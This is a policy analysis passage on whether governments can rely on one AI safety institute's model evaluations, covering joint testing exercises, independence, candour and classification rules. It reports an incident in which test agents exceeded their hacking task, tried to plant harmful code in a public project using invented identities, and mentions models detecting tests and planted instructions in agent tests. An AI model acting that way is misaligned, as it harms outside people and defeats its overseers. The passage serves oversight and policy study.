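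This was one failure in a system that had worked for decades, so it is a poor argument against relying on other states' tests in general. It is more useful as a lesson in what the certifying state has to get right. The FAA was both Boeing's regulator and part of its home government, and an American host would be in the same position with most frontier developers. A British host would not have that conflict of interest with American companies, but it would depend on them for access.

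### What carries over to frontier models

A chemical stays the same after its test, and drug companies and aircraft makers need a regulator's approval for important changes. A frontier developer, however, can alter a model's safeguards, tools or instructions within days without renaming it, and will often replace the whole model within a year. A host's finding would therefore have to name the exact version and lapse when the developer changed it. MCAS also shows the risk, because the manufacturer changed the software after the certifier had formed its view of it.

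The older fields also agreed on how to test. OECD states began joint work on particular chemicals in 1971 and ten years later adopted a duty to accept one another's data, supported by written test guidelines. Evaluators of frontier models have no settled equivalent, so governments have few agreed methods to commit to. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, so test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere than they would be for a chemical.

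Another difference, perhaps the largest, is whether the law requires companies to cooperate. A pesticide company that withholds its data cannot sell the pesticide. Mutual acceptance spares it from paying for repeated tests, and the OECD lists strong industry support among the reasons for the system's success. Frontier developers cooperate with the British and American institutes voluntarily, so an agreement to share results may bring them more scrutiny without removing any obligation.

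Common Criteria is a closer parallel, because much of the demand for its certificates comes from government buyers. Receiving states could create a similar demand by refusing to buy a model for public use unless the host had tested it. The British withdrawal shows how a voluntary scheme can decline when too few buyers ask for certificates. Attackers in both fields also keep inventing new techniques, so a product that passed its evaluation or a model whose safeguards held during a test may turn out to be vulnerable a month later.

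AI evaluation also differs in who runs the tests. In all four fields, companies or the laboratories they hire carry out most of the tests, and governments inspect the laboratories or review the results. An AI institute runs many of its tests itself, so foreign inspectors would have to examine a government body whose question sets are secret and whose staff may work with classified material. That is harder than inspecting a commercial toxicology laboratory, though the shadow certifications suggest that states will open sensitive technical work to a few trusted peers.

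Several features would still transfer with little change. A group of governments could let some members issue findings and others only receive them, and could require newcomers to accept other members' results before those members rely on theirs. It could inspect the host at regular intervals, though ten years would be far too long in this field. It could let any member disregard a finding for classified uses, and give members and developers a place to bring complaints. Present evaluations could support shared data at most, since the British institute, for one, issues no verdicts. A binding duty to accept the data would be premature until evaluators agree on methods.

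### The institutes' part in common standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three routes by which the institutes could help write those methods. It rates each route, by judgement rather than measurement, on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely states would regard it as legitimate, and how much technical expertise it could draw on.

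The first route is through the group of American allies that signed a declaration at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The paper rates this route high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, because the members are mostly rich countries, and other countries, especially China, might reject the results. It calls this group the best place to agree on test methods and safety thresholds, because its members have similar values and appetite for risk.

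Under the second route, the United States and China would negotiate directly, with or without the other signatories. The paper rates this route medium on both speed and legitimacy. It suggests using the route for standards that build trust between rivals, such as incident response plans, and leaving test methods to the allied group.

The third route is the existing joint committee on AI run by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, two private bodies in which national delegations have equal votes. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members, had published 31 standards and was preparing 35 more. Its broad membership gives it legitimacy, but it works slowly, usually revises a standard only every five years, and puts most of its texts behind a paywall. Each country has one representative body, normally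 a general standards organisation, so the institutes could only advise. The paper's example of a standard suited to this route is shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. That is an odd choice, because the paper also reports that NIST had listed interpretability among the topics that still needed basic scientific work. NIST considered shared practices for testing AI systems ready for standardisation.

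The routes can be combined, and the paper suggests that the allied group could write a standard first and submit it to the joint committee later. This order would suit a single point of contact, because the institutes that already test models could agree on a method fairly quickly and the host could begin to use it. But many of the governments that most need a host would be asked to rely on results from tests they had no part in designing. The institutes also need a mandate to develop standards. In 2024 the American institute had a mandate to help do this, while the British one would have needed a new or wider mandate.

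## What makes one country's evaluations credible to others

In the older fields, a state can vouch for a test once peer states have watched its testers at work. The international network of AI institutes has not set up comparable inspections, so a government considering whether to rely on a foreign institute has to judge that institute by its record.

### Five criteria

A host would have to satisfy the receiving states, the developers and its intelligence partners, meaning the domestic and foreign security agencies that give it secret information about threats. These three groups do not all want the same things.

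| Criterion | What it requires of the host | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It finds the dangerous capabilities a model has and does not report ones the model lacks | Receiving states, which cannot repeat the test; developers, because a false alarm may delay a release; intelligence partners, which plan defences around the findings |
| Independence | Neither the developer nor the host's own government can bend the tests, change the findings or block the report | Receiving states above all; developers, who fear that a host might use tests to favour its own companies |
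| Security | Models, trade secrets and threat information do not leak, and a model under test does no harm outside the test | Developers and intelligence partners, who supply the secrets; everyone else, because a test can go wrong in public |
| Candour | It reports bad news, including news of its own mistakes, as readily as good news | Receiving states; developers want to hear of a weakness first, and intelligence partners may want nobody else to hear of it |
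| Continuity | It keeps its access, staff and records for as long as others rely on its findings | Receiving states, which may have no alternative; developers and intelligence partners, for whom every new tester is a new risk |

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AISI in October 2024, gives the institute's reasons for trusting a government evaluator. An outside tester has no conflict of interest over the model, and a state body can also draw on national-security information. These two advantages are in tension, because an agency that shares secret information will usually want some influence over what the evaluator publishes.

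### Competence in three joint exercises

Members of the network have tested models together three times. They were trying out methods more than measuring dangers, so the exercises are a fairly good record of the mistakes institutes make.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran on the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024. One of the tests was GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Even so, Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

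The teams exchanged code and logs and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write and to how a program extracted the final answer from that text. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the mistakes Singapore first counted against the model came from the test itself. A government that had received only the 89.9% figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

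On another test, the differences in method were deliberate. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer, to see whether the model makes one up. The American team spent extra time on its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave basic instructions. The model's F1 score, which combines how much of its answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes, was 82.7% in the American test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in Britain's. If governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80%, they would have acted on the American result but not on the other two, although no team had made a mistake.

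The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found it much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But it had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make such comparisons fairer.

The second exercise, in February 2025, took up that problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered topics such as privacy, crime and tricks for overriding a model's instructions. Singapore led the work and gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. Safeguards were slightly weaker in the other languages, though both models stayed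 within about 10 to 15% of their English results. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An evaluator who could not read the language might easily mistake the warning for a refusal.

The grading model was an uneven substitute for those speakers, disagreeing with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who did what in the joint exercises. But Vij and colleagues report that the human reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers to check one another.

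*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members moved on to testing agents in July 2025. Britain led the tests on hacking, and Singapore led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the Singapore-led tests, the institutes gave 158 tasks in nine languages to two models equipped with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the innocent task, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

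Adan and colleagues found that verdicts on the agents from two further models differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would have differed in half of cases. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the reviewers could see the models' verdicts while deciding.

This evidence shows that a careful institute can get a number badly wrong, and that colleagues who see its logs can find out why within weeks. It does not prove that an institute can find a dangerous capability in an unreleased frontier model. To catch such errors, a host could let at least one other institute rerun a sample of its tests. Using an open-weight model would let them check the host's methods without any developer's permission.

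Finding what a developer has missed is better evidence of competence. Specialists at Britain's AISI broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. AISI says it has tested more than 30 advanced models and that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. Developers may have other reasons, such as keeping good relations with a government.

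Even a competent institute needs time to test a model properly. The British institute's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for automated tests, including checks and a report. Full red-teaming and uplift studies could take several more weeks. The developer sets the release date, so it has a large influence on how thorough the testing is. A host would have to state in its report to receiving states how long its evaluators had the model, since an all-clear after five days means much less than one after five weeks.

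### What the institutes agree on

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and found that they agreed on eight principles, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. An evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. It should read transcripts to catch errors and state how uncertain the results are. Its report should describe each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings in terms a policymaker can follow. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

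Members and companies left other questions open, including what evaluators should test first when money is short, how they should test a whole AI system instead of the model alone, how much they should disclose, and how flexible a common report template should be. The last two matter most for a single point of contact, because ten governments cannot easily compare or combine findings reported in different forms with different parts left out.

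The network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice on defining a test's purpose, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, keeping logs and finding bugs. These topics closely match the problems in the pilot. An institute that had followed this advice in 2024 would have recorded its text limit and scoring rule from the start, and the teams might have found Singapore's problem in an afternoon.

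Three members also published their own answers to the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible but would withhold test sets on weapons and hacking, and details of how to defeat safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators to ask first which decision a result could change, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments, with a mix of automated and human scoring.

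A receiving state can use all this to assess a host. But the guidance is advisory and aimed mainly at third-party evaluators, and the network has not announced any check on whether its own members follow it. Further guidance on agents is still pending, although the automated judges did worst on agents.

### Independence

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and keep assessing models over time.

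The paper's main distinction is between two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, from choosing harms and tasks to scoring answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. A university team might write excellent questions but be unable to use them if a company stopped paying for its computing. The paper also distinguishes institutes that set the rules of a test from those that contribute tasks under rules set by others.

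Adan and colleagues recorded the role of each of the network's ten members in each of three exercises to see who held which kind of control. The United States did not take part in the third, which left 29 records. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three. Australia never led but ran models in two exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office each ran them in one. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

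Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise its staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and in the third they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents would use. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring framework. The automated judges turned out to be especially unreliable in Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff, who were best able to notice this, had little control over the platform or the scoring.

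The evidence is thinner than the number of records, 29, suggests. Seven records list no role for the member they cover, because the pilot's report names only its three leaders. Published reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so an institute without documented model runs may still have run some. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. They may have agreed to specialise, and Canada's case suggests that a lack of wealth is not the whole explanation.

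The study also examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved only partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

A single point of contact would by design put receiving states in Kenya's position, or a weaker one. The paper recommends that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model, lead some part of the work and be free to publish separately. Direct access for everyone would defeat much of the purpose of having one host, but the other two recommendations would not. A receiving state could write tests for its own language or water system, decide how to score them and publish its interpretation of the results, while only the host handled the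 model.

The study probably makes the leading institutes look more independent than they would be with an unreleased frontier model. The developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open-weight model, can end an institute's access. Adan and colleagues judged African projects to have at most partial control of their infrastructure when a provider could withdraw their computing credits. By that standard, no institute that depends on voluntary access has full control. Adan and colleagues also cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

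An institute that refused to talk to developers would be more independent but would probably find less. In *Early lessons*, AISI asked developers for regular technical discussions before and during a test, because a company's own staff know best how to bring out its model's abilities. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its questions.

Closeness to intelligence agencies creates a similar difficulty. The Indian Express reported that some of the British institute's roughly 100 staff come from those agencies, and that it works with the national security services to prepare for new threats. The institute was the only non-American safety tester of Claude Mythos and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It is unclear whether the institute got access because of its ties to the agencies, but a developer with a dangerous model has good reason to prefer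 a tester used to keeping secrets.

A government on poor terms with London might see those ties as a reason for distrust and suspect the institute of concealing a weakness that British spies could use. The institute's reported findings include major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which offers some reassurance, but they cannot show whether it left anything out. Its public funding of about £360 million also both helps and hurts its credibility, though to a lesser degree, because it makes the institute independent of developers' money but dependent on ministers.

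### Security and the British testing incident

By 2024 the British institute was protecting secrets by dividing its staff into groups that saw only what they needed, using code names for companies and for each pre-release test, and having specialists try to break into its systems. These measures protect against leaks, but the July 2026 incident that led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests was a different kind of failure.

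The evaluation compared two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking. The institute ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten of those runs in which an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to try to persuade the person who had to approve it. The person refused. The investigation found no resulting harm.

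The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the model. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made it seem to the agent that the task could not be solved within the rules. This made those runs more dangerous and less useful as measurements, because a score on an apparently impossible task is weak evidence of how well a model does the intended one.

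General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Before resuming its most dangerous tests, AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. Designers now have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do in that case. They also check that the task can be solved in the intended way. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI described on 1 October as a first phase.

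Competence and security are hard to reconcile, because a model without internet access may fail a task that it would have completed with a downloaded tool. Seah and colleagues used simulated tools that could not harm anyone, but this made their tests less realistic. A host could run most tests in a closed environment and allow limited, supervised internet access for the few that need it. It would then have to list the restrictions beside each result, so that a receiving state did not treat a failure caused by the restrictions as evidence that the model is harmless.

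One incident does not disqualify an institute, particularly when developers with far more money had similar incidents in the same months. But it does affect who has to trust the host. A developer that lends a model worries mainly about leaks, and in this case the agents did not attack the institute's own systems. The public, however, bore some of the risk without having a say in the test. If one institute tested for ten governments, all ten would share the embarrassment of a serious accident and perhaps some of the responsibility for it.

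### Candour

The British institute, AISI, published its account within weeks of the incident. It named the two models, admitted errors in its design and monitoring, and said it intended to have METR, the Californian evaluator, carry out an independent review. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. This is good but imperfect evidence of candour, because the institute had to warn GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and other people affected, so the story might have come out anyway.

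Evaluators may find it harder to be candid about other people's products. Vij and colleagues named the two models that the network tested in ten languages but did not say which results belonged to which model. In Kiswahili, the results differed by up to 31 percentage points. A Kenyan ministry could learn that its choice of model mattered a great deal, but not which model to choose. Anonymity may have been reasonable in an exercise about methods, but it would remove the most useful fact from a host's report to the governments relying on it.

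A hypothetical example shows how much harm a lack of candour can do. Suppose that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous capability. The host detects it in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability, and the host catches 80 of them and misses 20. Of the other 900, it raises the alarm for 90 and clears 810. It therefore gives 830 all-clears, 20 of them to models with the capability, so the risk that remains after an all-clear is 20 ÷ 830, or 2.4%.

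Now suppose that the host reports 30% of its alarms as all-clears, perhaps because a minister is worried about a trade deal. It cannot tell real alarms from false ones, so it suppresses 24 of the 80 real ones and 27 of the 90 false ones. It now gives 881 all-clears, 44 of them for dangerous models. The remaining risk is 44 ÷ 881, or 5.0%, about twice what it was before.

| Share of alarms suppressed | Risk that remains after an all-clear |
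|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| 30% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| All | 10.0% |

If the host suppresses every alarm, the receiving state learns nothing from an all-clear, and the risk is still 10%, the same as without any test. A candid but less competent host would do as much damage as one that suppresses 30% of alarms only if its detection rate fell from 80% to about 57%.

Receiving states would also find it hard to notice. After 20 models, an honest host would have raised 3.4 alarms on average and the other host 2.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. A government could compare test methods and staff numbers for years without learning whether the host was honest.

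To stay honest, the host might say nothing when it could not share an alarm. Its all-clears would then be as reliable as before, with a remaining risk of 2.4%. But in this example, 24 of the 51 models it kept silent about (47%) would be dangerous, the same proportion as among the models for which it did raise an alarm. Receiving states would soon learn to read silence as a warning. To keep the secret, the host would also have to stay silent about some models for which it had raised no alarm, withholding useful findings.

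Preregistration makes it harder for a host state to suppress results. The British institute writes and reviews its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives a model. If a host gave receiving states that plan in advance, they would know which results to expect and could ask about any that were missing. The host could still falsify a result, but it would have to lie to its partners, which is a bigger step than leaving a result out. Lying would be riskier still if a second institute had access to the logs.

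### Continuity

Adan and colleagues treat continuity as depending more on institutions than on projects. All twelve of their African projects ran on time-limited grants, credits or other resources. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, according to the public record, no computers of its own for the work. A host would need a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and its own computers, because every new model needs a new test.

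A testing institute would also need access to the models. In September 2026, the United States asked for new models to be withheld from British testers until it had reviewed them, The Indian Express reported. In a letter published the same month, the British institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The institute still had the skill to run the tests, and its government still wanted them, but its access to that model depended on people in another country. States receiving its results would have had no influence over those people either.

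This may also make hosts less candid. A host that expects to ask the same developer for its next model in three months has a reason to soften this month's report. Receiving states could reduce the temptation by agreeing with the host beforehand on what it must report and when. The host could then tell an unhappy developer that the agreement required it to report what it did.

Evaluators also need to be able to check old findings when they discover a flaw in a test. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* draws on a case from the same summer, in which several companies disclosed problems with evaluations run by the security firm Irregular, which later traced them to a single flaw in one test scenario. It raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers such a flaw months later can tell a customer if that customer's test was affected. The question would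 be urgent for nine governments that had kept a model in their hospitals because of one host's report. The host could answer it only if it had recorded the exact version of the model and the configuration of every run, and had kept a list of who received the results.

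## How classification stops evaluation results from being shared

A host with skilled evaluators who are willing to report bad news may still have to withhold a finding because its own law or an ally's makes the finding secret. Governments legally restrict classified information to people with clearance and a need to know it. Evaluators encounter it mostly in tests of weapons and hacking, the dangers that receiving states have most reason to ask about.

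### Who may see a secret and who may pass it on

The main American rules, in a 2009 executive order, sort classified information into three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) by how much damage a leak could do. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, to trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. The person also needs a reason to see the particular information, so a chemist cleared for top secret work on nerve agents has no right to read classified material about submarines. Anyone who copies or paraphrases classified material into a new document has to carry the marking over, so one classified question can make a page of an evaluation report classified.

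Originator control is the rule that a recipient of classified information may not pass it on without the consent of the government that produced it. Governments write this rule into their security agreements with one another. In a typical American agreement, the recipient promises to protect the information about as well as the sender does, use it only for the agreed purpose, respect any patents and trade secrets in it, and ask before giving it to a third country. The agreement allows the two sides to exchange information but doesn't require either to send any.

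Governments defend this rule even when the information is no longer much of a secret. In 2010 the British Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs, based on American intelligence, about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. An American court had already published similar findings, but the foreign secretary still opposed publication, arguing that the United States might share less intelligence in future. In 2013 Parliament made it much harder for litigants to obtain such material. A British institute that passed on an American test result without permission would put the same intelligence-sharing relationship at risk.

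### One result on its way to a third government

Suppose American testers run a classified test and find that a new model can disable a common type of water-pump controller in six out of ten attempts. Britain is the host, and one of the receiving states uses these controllers in its waterworks.

1. The American agency that wrote the test marks the result secret, because the result shows what the agency was testing for.
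2. The agency decides whether Britain may have the result. The two countries have had a general security agreement since 1961, so it may well agree, but it can limit the release to particular British bodies. If the result contains the developer's confidential information, the developer may have to consent as well.
3. Cleared staff at the British institute read the result and use it in their own report on the model. The passages that rely on it keep their American marking.
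4. Britain asks the United States for permission to tell the receiving state. American officials consider whether they would give that government the result themselves, and whether it has cleared officials and secure systems to store it.
5. The receiving state's water ministry now knows of the danger, but a private company without cleared staff runs the waterworks. To warn the company in useful detail, the ministry has to ask again, through Britain.

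The warning needs at least three American decisions, plus the developer's consent if the developer has a say. If each of the four had an independent 80% chance of approval, the waterworks would have a 41% chance of getting the warning (0.8⁴). If they took two weeks each, one after another, the warning would arrive after eight weeks, when the model might already be on sale. Each additional consent adds a chance of refusal or delay, even though real decisions are not independent and officials can move quickly in an emergency.

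If British evaluators found the same weakness with questions they had written themselves, Britain would be the originator and could tell any government without American consent, subject to its own secrecy law and its agreement with the developer. The case is less clear if an American tip had led them to test that controller. A host that relies heavily on American threat information will probably run better tests, but it will be free to report fewer of the results.

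### Nuclear weapons information and the NNSA tests

The US Atomic Energy Act is stricter about nuclear weapons than the rules for most other subjects. Information is usually classified only if an authorised official decides it should be and the government owns or controls it. Under the Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The same applies to information about producing plutonium and enriched uranium.

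Lawyers dispute whether this rule can bind private people who work something out from public sources. The US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when others published similar material, so no higher court settled the question. It could matter again for AI models, because an evaluator without clearance who got a model to work out part of a weapon design might have produced a secret they had no right to hold. Private and foreign testers therefore have legal as well as moral reasons to leave this subject to the government.

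The Act also forbids giving Restricted Data to another country except under a special agreement that Congress has had a chance to review. A country can receive weapon-design information only if it has already made substantial progress towards its own nuclear weapons, an exception Congress added in 1958 with Britain in mind. The United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defence Agreement that July. It allows them to exchange classified information for purposes such as defence planning, training, and assessing what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons. Each may also share weapon-design information to improve the other's weapons.

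The negotiators could not have foreseen tests of AI models, but a test of whether a model could help an enemy build a bomb might well fall under the assessment of enemies' capabilities. If both governments agreed, Britain could receive the results and perhaps the questions. Britain could pass them to a third country only if the United States confirmed that American law allowed it to share them with that country directly, and then gave permission. Most countries have no agreement that would meet this legal condition. Britain is therefore unusually well placed to learn what American nuclear testers find, but can hardly share those findings with the receiving states more easily than any other country could.

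The best-known nuclear tests of an AI model show how little information about evaluation results reaches other governments. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons within the Department of Energy, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Its specialists tried to get the model to help with uses such as weapon development, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

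Anthropic explained that the government had expertise for such tests that companies lacked. The company did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. A foreign government could learn from the announcement that competent people had looked for the danger, but not whether they had found it. It could infer little from Anthropic's continuing to sell Claude, since the company might have found a problem and fixed it.

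### Which parts of an evaluation are secret

| Part of the evaluation | Why a government might keep it secret | What a receiving state loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat knowledge in the questions | The choice of questions shows which steps weapons experts consider difficult | The means to judge whether the test was relevant |
| Elicitation methods | Criminals could use them to get the same help from the model | The means to repeat the test or notice a half-hearted one |
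| Scores | They show attackers which model would help them most | The size of the danger |
| Thresholds | A developer could adjust a model to score just below the line | The meaning of the host's conclusion |
| Vulnerabilities found | Attackers could exploit them until somebody repairs the software | The chance to protect its own systems |

A software flaw usually stops being sensitive soon after most users have patched it, while knowledge of how to build a bomb may stay dangerous for generations. A score is often the easiest part of an evaluation to release, because knowing that a model answered 70% of the questions correctly reveals little about the questions themselves. But the score may still be classified if the agency treats the whole report as one document.

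A developer's commercial secrets follow different rules from classified information. They include how the company trained the model, how the model works inside, and who the company's customers are. Contracts and trade secret law protect them, and in the United States an official who discloses them without legal authority can commit a crime. But the company owns them and can release them whenever it likes, and no security clearance gives a foreign official a right to see them. The government controls the release of state secrets, so Anthropic could not have published a classified NNSA finding about its own model without permission.

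One document can contain both national security information and confidential commercial information. In October 2026 the US government refused to release 28 records, nearly all emails, used to tell AI laboratories which "trusted partners" it had cleared to use a new model before release. It claimed protection on both grounds because the names came from customer lists that the White House had received in confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). If a host's report contained such a list, the host would need consent from both a government and a company to share it.

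### The June order and the halt to public reports

American evaluations became much more secret in 2026, though they had never been fully open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. But the American centre, then called CAISI, had published some of its assessments.

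Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the classified cyber test and the government's 30-day preview of new models. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. A model that crosses the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order provides for confidentiality for developers and protection of their intellectual property.

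Under the order, agencies share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments. An ally could still receive an assessment under a security agreement, but nobody is required to offer one. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

Accounts of the halt to CAISI's public reports mostly go back to one *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June, available in full in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its work inside the government. Some officials saw the halt as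 a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation.

No official in that article gave a security reason for the halt. The White House spokeswoman said only that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributed the story to the *Journal* and its unnamed sources. A day after the article, Mahasenan (2026) wrote in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that officials argued publication could expose sensitive information about frontier systems, but did not name the officials. That may well have been the reason, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the halt.

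On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to allow publication where possible. The *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) also relies on the *Journal* article as evidence for the halt. Budd pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared American and Chinese models and exposed security weaknesses in the Chinese ones. These reports concerned foreign products and suited American policy, so fear of revealing American companies' secrets does not explain why they would have stopped too.

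The halt was still in force in November, according to the Associated Press, although CAISI's partner Scale AI was able to release its DualChem results during it. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If both reports are right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

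### The secret framework of August

The administration completed its voluntary framework for reviewing models by the deadline of 1 August but declined to publish it. The benchmarks and the threshold were classified. An official said at the time that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

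The White House presented the framework to leading companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present had agreed to it, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that the White House had announced no agreement and no participant had publicly described one. The framework reportedly left out open models, although The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them.

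The administration defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework was still changing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that it also argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a good reason to hide the questions, since a detailed test of hacking skills would help attackers improve their own systems, but a poor one for hiding who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but told The Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

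Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked how it would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would be involved, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They feared that unpredictable limits on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones, and called for a public framework in law. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A host could likewise send receiving states an unclassified report and put any classified material in an annex.

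The administration has since become more secretive. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first release ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost all of it (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

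On 30 October the government withheld all 30 further records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The records included the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information.

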